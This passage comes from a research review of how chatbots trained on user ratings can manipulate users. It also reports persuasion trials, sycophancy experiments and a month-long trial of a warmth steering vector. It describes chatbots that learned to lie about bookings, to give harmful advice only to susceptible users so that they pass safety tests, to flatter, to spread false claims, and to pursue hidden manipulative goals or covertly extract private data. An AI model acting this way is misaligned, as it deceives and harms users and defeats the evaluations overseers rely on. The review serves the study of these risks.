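The booking chatbot's test scores did not change, even though it had learned to lie to customers. Adding safety data to the therapy training more than halved the first score but did not make the chatbot much safer for susceptible users. The test questions contain no sign that a user is susceptible, so a chatbot that misbehaves only around such users can pass. In the comments under the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that the same tests would give much worse results if the prompts included such signs.

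### What changed in the simulated users

Most of this happened without any change in what users wanted. In therapy talk, the user already wants permission when the conversation starts, gets it in a single reply and rewards it. The political users also start with their opinions already formed. In the booking setting, the chatbot leads the user to believe in a reservation that doesn't exist, but the user still wants an assistant that makes real bookings and would presumably take back the thumbs-up after finding no reservation at the restaurant.

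Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming", meaning that the chatbot exploits flaws in how users already give ratings. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changing a person's values.

Of the experiment's settings, the advice setting comes closest to one where the chatbot changes the values by which users rate it. The chatbot's first reply affects what the user does, which affects how the user rates the second reply, and training rewards the chatbot for both ratings. This gives the chatbot the kind of incentive to influence users that the formal model describes. However, the user's experience changes rather than their values. The transplant patient is in a better mood after skipping the pills, but has not come to think that a good adviser should leave out the risk of organ rejection. The simulation was also designed so that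 harmful actions led to higher ratings, and the chatbot only had to discover this link.

A lasting change in users' standards would probably require longer conversations. The researchers tried training over up to ten exchanges, but it became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. They reasonably attribute this to their method, but the prediction that influencing users earns more reward over longer horizons remains untested.

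### Whether such users are realistic

One objection is that the researchers invented the users and gave them the weaknesses that the chatbot exploited. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and harmful actions don't reliably turn out to be pleasant. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings. They don't estimate how often it does. They also cite the 2% result, which means that only a small minority of real users would have to give ratings like these for this to happen. Some people do like to hear that they are right, or rate a reply before its bad effects appear. Others can't see everything the chatbot did, and a few may want to corrupt it.

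The reply is persuasive about whether such users exist, but less so about how strongly they would affect training, because the simulated users rated every chatbot response, and fairly consistently. If a chatbot urged a real person to take heroin, that person might be appalled, or might close the app without rating anything.

Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, which would have been expensive and, because the advice was so harmful, ethically difficult. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were outside annotators, about whom a model usually has no information. Users should be easier to exploit because they reveal so much about themselves in conversation.

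### Larger models and later experiments

The original paper also reports harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Later results were less uniform. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others. In the therapy setting, this gap tended to shrink as model size increased, with a rank correlation of −0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the other two settings it tended to grow, with correlations of 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics.

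To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues altered the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. In therapy talk, the instructions cast the chatbot as a therapist and state that the user is vulnerable, and larger models respond to this more cautiously. In the advice setting, the only sign of vulnerability is that the user writes in a validation-seeking way, which larger models are better at detecting and exploiting. Safety training also mattered. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without it did roughly as much harm in therapy talk as the smallest chat models. The training method compares several replies to the same message, so it can reinforce only what a model already tends to produce, and a safety-trained model may seldom produce harmful replies.

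These experiments used models much smaller than the largest commercial ones, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for the largest models or for real people's feedback. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used a similar KTO loop with biased users and measured general honesty. The honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, fell substantially when nearly 40% of the users were biased.

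Polite users can also cause an assistant to be trained on its failures. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated small assistants that retrained every night on the attempts their users seemed happy with. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed the task. A separate model classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

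## Persuasion trials: what a conversation changes and how long it lasts

Simulated users change only in the ways their designers allow. Researchers run randomised trials to find out how conversation changes real people. In these trials, some participants talk with a chatbot that tries to persuade them and others do not. The trials mainly test the first of the four links, that using a chatbot changes the user.

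### Conspiracy beliefs

For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to the evidence the person had given. A control group talked with the same model about an unrelated subject, so any effect of merely chatting with an AI, or of answering the same question twice, would have appeared in both groups.

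The conversations lowered belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and roughly a quarter of the participants ended up below the middle of the scale. Two months later the effect had not shrunk. Participants also believed somewhat less in other conspiracy theories, which the model had not discussed with them.

The arguments seem to have mattered more than who made them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues reduce these beliefs even when people take the AI for a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are talking to an AI, not because of it.

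These are changes of belief. Someone who stops believing the moon landings were staged presumably wanted the truth about them all along. The method depends on this, because evidence persuades only people who already think evidence matters.

### Political attitudes

Conversation also changes people's views on policy, even though these depend on priorities as well as facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations took nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale of agreement.

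*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around three national elections, with nearly 6,000 participants, and around a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effects were smaller in the United States, where a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not apply to a real campaign.

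A third set of trials, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

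Changing what people think does not reliably change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and type of conversation and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on actions such as signing a petition. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to act.

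### What made the chatbots persuasive

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different instructions. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to people's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

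GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. The reward model closely resembles the preference model in RLHF, but it predicts persuasion rather than approval.

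The most persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. Across the three experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers instructed it to use facts. The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive, since telling a large Llama model to make information up made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Plausibly, a chatbot that has to supply many facts may run out of true ones. In the election experiments, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all of them to stay truthful.

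The 2026 trials also linked persuasion to the number of claims. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

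### How much is left months later

Most of the effect on political attitudes faded:

| Trial | What the researchers measured | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | All of it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Policy attitudes (GPT-4o only) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Views on candidates and a ballot measure | More than a month | About a third |
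| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect on policy attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on conspiracy beliefs may have lasted because few people later hear a good rebuttal to the correction, whereas people keep hearing arguments for both sides in political news.

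These figures measure the lasting effect of one or two short conversations. A person who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same view again before the first effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that effects outside the laboratory may depend on how often people talk with AI.

### Opinionated writing assistants

AI can also shift opinions without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. The suggestions changed both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

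*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar shift in two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Few people realised that the assistant was pushing them, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning participants about the bias did not prevent the shift.

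Suspicion seems to protect people more when a chatbot argues openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, and people who believed it was politically biased were harder to persuade.

Autocomplete is closer to everyday use than a debate is, since people accept its suggestions to save effort. But both sets of experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing, so they don't show how long the changes last.

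### Moral judgments and values

Evidence about values is much more limited. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI recommendations with reasons influenced moral judgments roughly as much as social pressure from other people did. Recommendations without reasons had less influence.

Very few studies have measured moral judgments again weeks later. One exception is Teng, Zhong and colleagues' *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which recruited 53 participants at the University of Hong Kong. They rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change the rating and four with one that kept to non-moral subjects. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above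 5 and for a stricter view if the rating was below 5.

When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Ratings of the control scenarios hardly changed. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

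With this design, the ratings could have shifted even without the chatbot's influence. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer a second time. The control scenarios would not necessarily reveal this drift, because they mixed high ratings with low ones, and their drifts could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. A larger trial in which the chatbot also pushed some ratings away from the middle would be more convincing, especially as only 26 people contributed to the result for stricter views.

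Even if the effect is real, participants may have changed their verdict on nepotism without changing their moral standards. They may, for example, have thought of a new excuse for the manager. Their views on how severely to punish each act changed much less consistently. Asking them to rate scenarios the chatbot had never discussed would be a better test of whether their standards had changed. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a two-month trial of talking avatars that encourage sustainable shopping, raises a similar concern. The effect of a conversation about packaging may last longer when people repeat the same shopping task than it does on their broader environmental beliefs.

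Intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong, is closer to a standard of judgment. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a trial with 400 participants, a reflective conversation with an AI moderately increased intellectual humility, and the effect was just as large 14 days later. People who become more aware that they make mistakes may want an adviser to point them out. A chatbot may therefore be able to change what people want from advice, though most people would welcome this particular change.

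Longer use may also change what people want from AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on subjects the researchers assigned. Their preferences about emotional support shifted even when they had not chosen to get it from an AI. But people can come to want a different confidant without changing their idea of what makes a confidant good.

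### How participants rated the chatbots

In most of these trials, participants did not mark the chatbot down for trying to sway them, so their ratings would not discourage it from trying. Teng and colleagues found no significant difference in how likeable or convincing participants found the persuading chatbot and the neutral one. The researchers infer that participants were unaware of the influence, but participants could also have noticed it and not minded.

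In the 2026 charity trial, participants rated the AI above the professional fundraisers for the strength of its arguments, how much it taught them, its empathy and how enjoyable it was to talk to. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. In the political conversations, slowing the AI down and shortening its replies made it less persuasive and lowered its ratings. Scores for argument strength and learning fell by about 12 points out of 100, and scores for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by 6 or 7. Longer, quicker replies might improve both persuasion and ratings, so this does not prove that being persuaded by the AI makes people rate it more highly.

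A chatbot can also win approval without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI or another person, or had no discussion. They found the AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups.

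Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while others read one-sided information cards. The chatbot always had a hidden goal. Under explicit steering, the researchers instructed it to pursue the goal with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, about 30% of its replies contained such a tactic under explicit steering and 9% under non-explicit steering.

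Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before learning about the hidden goal. The share who changed sides counts only people who had started out on the opposite side from the chatbot:

| Subject and steering | Changed sides | Helpful | Enjoyable | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, non-explicit | 46% | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.70 |
| Policy, explicit | 49% | 4.24 | 4.09 | 3.50 |
| Finance, non-explicit | 62% | 3.90 | 3.81 | 3.56 |
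| Finance, explicit | 65% | 4.06 | 3.97 | 3.47 |
| Health, non-explicit | 41% | 2.71 | 2.90 | 2.48 |
| Health, explicit | 55% | 3.16 | 3.21 | 2.64 |

Among people who read the cards, 31% changed sides on policy, 35% on finance and 46% on health. The chatbot was therefore more persuasive than the cards on policy and finance, but on health it was more persuasive only under explicit steering.

In the policy conversations, people rated the version instructed to manipulate them as just as helpful and enjoyable as the other version, but less balanced. A thumbs-up is more like a general rating of helpfulness than a specific rating of balance, so it might not reflect this difference. In the health conversations, the version instructed to manipulate changed more minds and was rated higher on all three measures. Akbulut and colleagues think that Gemini's safety training may have made its health conversations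 less engaging in general, so the instructions may have helped partly by making them livelier. The study did not include a chatbot without a hidden goal, so it cannot show how much the goal itself lowered ratings.

The same limit applies to *Power of Words*, for which Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) built chatbots that covertly sought private details from 84 participants in China. The baseline chatbot did this without special tactics. A version that adapted its tactics to each user was rated at least as highly as the baseline for usability, trust and satisfaction, and significantly higher on all three when it sought personal details in general rather than one particular kind. Participants often took its questions as a sign that it wanted to help. They were less pleased with some chatbots that used a single tactic throughout or chose tactics at random, and complained that these went off-topic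 or sounded robotic, so clumsiness seems to have lowered approval more than prying did.

### When persuasion makes a better judge

Persuasion can also make users better judges of a chatbot's answers. Someone who gives up a false belief because of good evidence can better tell whether the next answer is right, so their later ratings should be more reliable. The conspiracy trial supports this view most clearly. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. When participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, the conversations did not reduce their belief in it. The humility trial also supports this view, as does the finding that invented facts did not make a chatbot more persuasive.

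However, the benefit depends on the chatbot being accurate, and users are poor at checking that. In the 2026 trials, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so a chatbot can use the same skill to instill false beliefs or to correct them.

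When a dispute is about facts, checking a chatbot's claims can show whether it informed or misled its users. Fact-checking is less useful for the Hong Kong participants, because it cannot settle how harshly they ought to judge a manager who promotes a relative.

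## Experiments on flattering advice and how people rate it

In most persuasion trials, a chatbot tries to move people away from what they already think. A chatbot can also change people by agreeing with them, because someone who half suspects they behaved badly may then drop the suspicion. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of change and people's ratings of the chatbot in the same sessions.

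### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They counted how often each model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed it 49% more often than people did.

The prompts came from three sources. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This seems to mean percentage points, since the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and would put the models at about 87%. Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer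 in 51% of them. The remaining prompts described harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work, and the models endorsed 47% of these actions.

The Decoder describes one forum post whose author had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the author's intention to clean up commendable.

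These percentages leave out replies that took no clear side. On the ordinary requests for advice, the median model took a side only 885 times, so we can infer little from the high rate about the rest of its advice.

The choice of human comparison also matters. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter in *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University points out that people flatter one another too, and that highly rated online comments may not reflect this (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their reply, Cheng and colleagues defend the use of outsiders with no stake in the dispute, since many users see a chatbot as a neutral source. They leave open whether friends would have agreed with the person more often.

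### Three experiments on disputes

The 804 participants in the first experiment and 801 in the second each imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In each dispute, the forum had judged the person wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Participants read either a reply that affirmed the person's behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. The first experiment also compared warm, human-like replies with machine-like ones. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply.

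The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Each of its 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed the participant's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so that people's views could shift, and for fairly minor ones, to avoid distressing anyone (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

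After the conversation, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also rated the chatbot. The table shows how many points the flattering replies added or took away, compared with the critical ones, on scales of about seven points:

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict |
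|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the real conflicts, people who talked with the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They were also 13% more likely to say they would come back to the chatbot. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters written after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice.

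The real conflicts produced smaller effects than the imagined ones, perhaps because people already had settled opinions about their own lives. A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

The main weakness is that one chatbot affirmed people and the other disapproved of them, so the gap of about one point could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, flattery had not made people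 blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but this result suggests that the critical chatbot may account for a good part of the gap.

### Two explanations for the high ratings

Cheng and colleagues' participants may simply like agreement, in which case they would have enjoyed the flattering replies from the start, whether or not the replies changed their minds. Or the chatbot may have convinced them that they were right, and they then gave it credit for being right too.

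The second explanation requires no change in a person's standard of judgment. Once a chatbot has convinced the man who argued with his sister that she dodged her share of caring for their father, its verdict seems fair to him, and he rates it highly by the same standard as before.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows how a user's belief can decide a rating. Novices used chatbots to work on technical problems. One participant doubted that the problem was overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones, but a chatbot said that it was. The participant still disagreed at the end, and so rated the chatbot's reliability as low. If the chatbot had changed the participant's mind, the rating would presumably have been higher.

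Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the chatbots at random, so they can conclude that flattery made people feel more in the right and rate the chatbot higher than criticism did. But they cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because each flattering conversation both pleased people and argued their side. A correlation between feeling right and rating the chatbot highly would not be enough to do so either, since people who love agreement might score high on both.

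Experiments could test whether people rate flattering chatbots highly because they like agreement or because the chatbot convinced them they were right. One test would measure how right people feel before the conversation as well as after it. People who are already certain can't be convinced much further, so if flattery raises their ratings as much as it raises doubters' ratings, a liking for agreement is enough to explain the effect. Another test would add a chatbot that tries to persuade people they were wrong. If people reward whoever convinces them, those it persuades should rate it about as highly as other people rate the flattering chatbot.

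Neither test would detect a change in people's standards. Detecting one would again require people to rate the same replies before and after. Those replies should be about strangers' disputes, so that people's new beliefs about their own conflict don't affect their ratings.

### Separating pleasure from persuasion

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people, reported by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Participants discussed subjects such as gun control and abortion with chatbots that affirmed or challenged their views, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. In the first experiment, participants rated their attitude and their certainty before and after the conversation (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than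 average"*). Affirming chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and challenging ones did the opposite.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated the participant or disagreed. The effect on how extreme and certain people's views were came mainly from one-sided facts, while the effect on enjoyment came from validation. This supports the first explanation, because what people enjoyed about flattery was not what did most to change their minds. But this result covers only enjoyment. People also saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, and those judgments could well depend on what they already believed or had just come to believe.

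People can recognise flattery if they are asked about it directly in a questionnaire, but a thumbs-up button doesn't record whether they noticed it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones.

Warning people about flattery affects their ratings more clearly than it affects their beliefs. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. The chatbot was much like the one in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment. Some people saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a version adding that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both warnings lowered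 people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, people gave higher ratings to replies they thought a person had written, but flattery influenced them about equally whether they thought a person or a chatbot had written the reply. This suggests that ratings can fall while the conviction behind them stays the same.

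The evidence from the warnings is weaker than the title suggests. The two warnings lowered people's sense of being right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not far below their effect on some of the ratings. The researchers had decided in advance to treat an effect as negligible only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For the sense of being right, the margins of error extend to about 0.2, so the effect doesn't meet that standard.

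### Whether more flattery earns higher ratings

Even if people like agreement, two studies suggest that a chatbot's ratings don't keep rising as it becomes more flattering. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy above agreement, one was mildly sycophantic and one was strongly sycophantic. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept wrong answers to factual questions. The accurate version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

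On five-point scales, participants rated the accurate version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, so a difference in how many minds it changed probably doesn't explain the accurate version's low ratings. But participants became less confident in 14% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 4% with the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it.

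Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra flattery can lower ratings. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then made their decision after talking with an ordinary chatbot, after talking with a more flattering one, or without talking to a chatbot. Participants rated the more flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed slightly less willing to use it again, in a choice that had real consequences for a few of them.

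The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings who talked to it ended up closer together than those who had no conversation, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think its useful information outweighed its flattery. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected the conversations to push people further apart. People who talked to the more flattering chatbot ended up about as far apart as those who had no conversation.

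These results need not contradict Cheng and colleagues', because people may want different things from advice about an investment than from advice about their own conduct. Cheng and colleagues also compared flattery with disapproval, whereas the ordinary chatbots in the other two studies were already agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of validation users like best. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer ones. If they are right, training on ratings would make a blunt chatbot more agreeable but would not make an already agreeable one much more so for the average user. Some users may want more validation than the average user does, and in Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to treat such users differently.

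### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also studied repeated exposure. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People found the flattering chatbot more understanding and helpful than the neutral one, but they did not feel significantly more certain of their own views. This again suggests that people can rate flattery highly without being convinced by it.

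Users of both the flattering and the neutral chatbot felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering one. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they could not have been adapting to each user. The other ratings people gave after each conversation stayed level or fell slightly. If people had been coming to prefer flattering advice, one might have expected their ratings of its helpfulness to rise, though three weeks may be too short for that.

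People's view of their friends and families may have changed more. At the end, those with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from people close to them. Their average satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot, although both groups spent about as much time with other people. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot leads people to expect more from human relationships. That would change the standard by which people judge their friends, but not necessarily the one by which they judge chatbots.

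In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. All 500 were new recruits, so their choices can't show whether three weeks of flattery changes which chatbot a person prefers.

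## A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

A larger, four-week trial varied a chatbot's warmth instead of how much it flattered people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

The trial uses a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure people take in an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may keep going back to a slot machine long after it stopped being fun. A thumbs-up after a reply mostly measures liking and a return visit is closer to a measure of wanting, but neither shows whether the conversation did the person any good.

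### Turning the warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues varied how much the chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses simulated emotions, claims to have had its own experiences, reveals more about itself over time, and signals that it is invested in the user.

Written instructions can make a chatbot behave this way, but a participant could undo them by asking for a different style. The researchers therefore used a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

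new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers fitted the vector using nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one. An algorithm adjusted the vector so that adding it made the warm replies more likely and the cold ones less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse. The researchers then scale the vector by a multiplier, λ (lambda). At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 0.5 they add half the vector, and at −1 they subtract all of it. The trial used the settings −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

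Users could not easily override these settings. In tests at slightly stronger settings, asking the model to change style partway through a conversation moved its warmth by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only written instructions.

The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Some of the trial's results may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with users rather than from its friendliness.

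Participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers chose at random which version each person got, whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and whether the conversations were about the person's emotional life or British policy. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparing the studies gives weaker evidence than comparing versions. To measure the effect of warmth, they mainly compared the two warm versions (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

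### Ratings over twenty conversations

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. Over the whole month, the warm versions scored 7.4 points higher than the cold ones for being engaging and 5.4 points higher for being likeable.

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank, though, from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Their ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions rose by about 0.19. At those rates, the lead would have disappeared after roughly another 11 sessions, but novelty often wears off quickly at first and then more slowly.

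Participants found the warm and cold versions equally helpful, and this did not change significantly during the month. They did enjoy the warm versions more. Giving the chatbot a memory did not affect any of these ratings.

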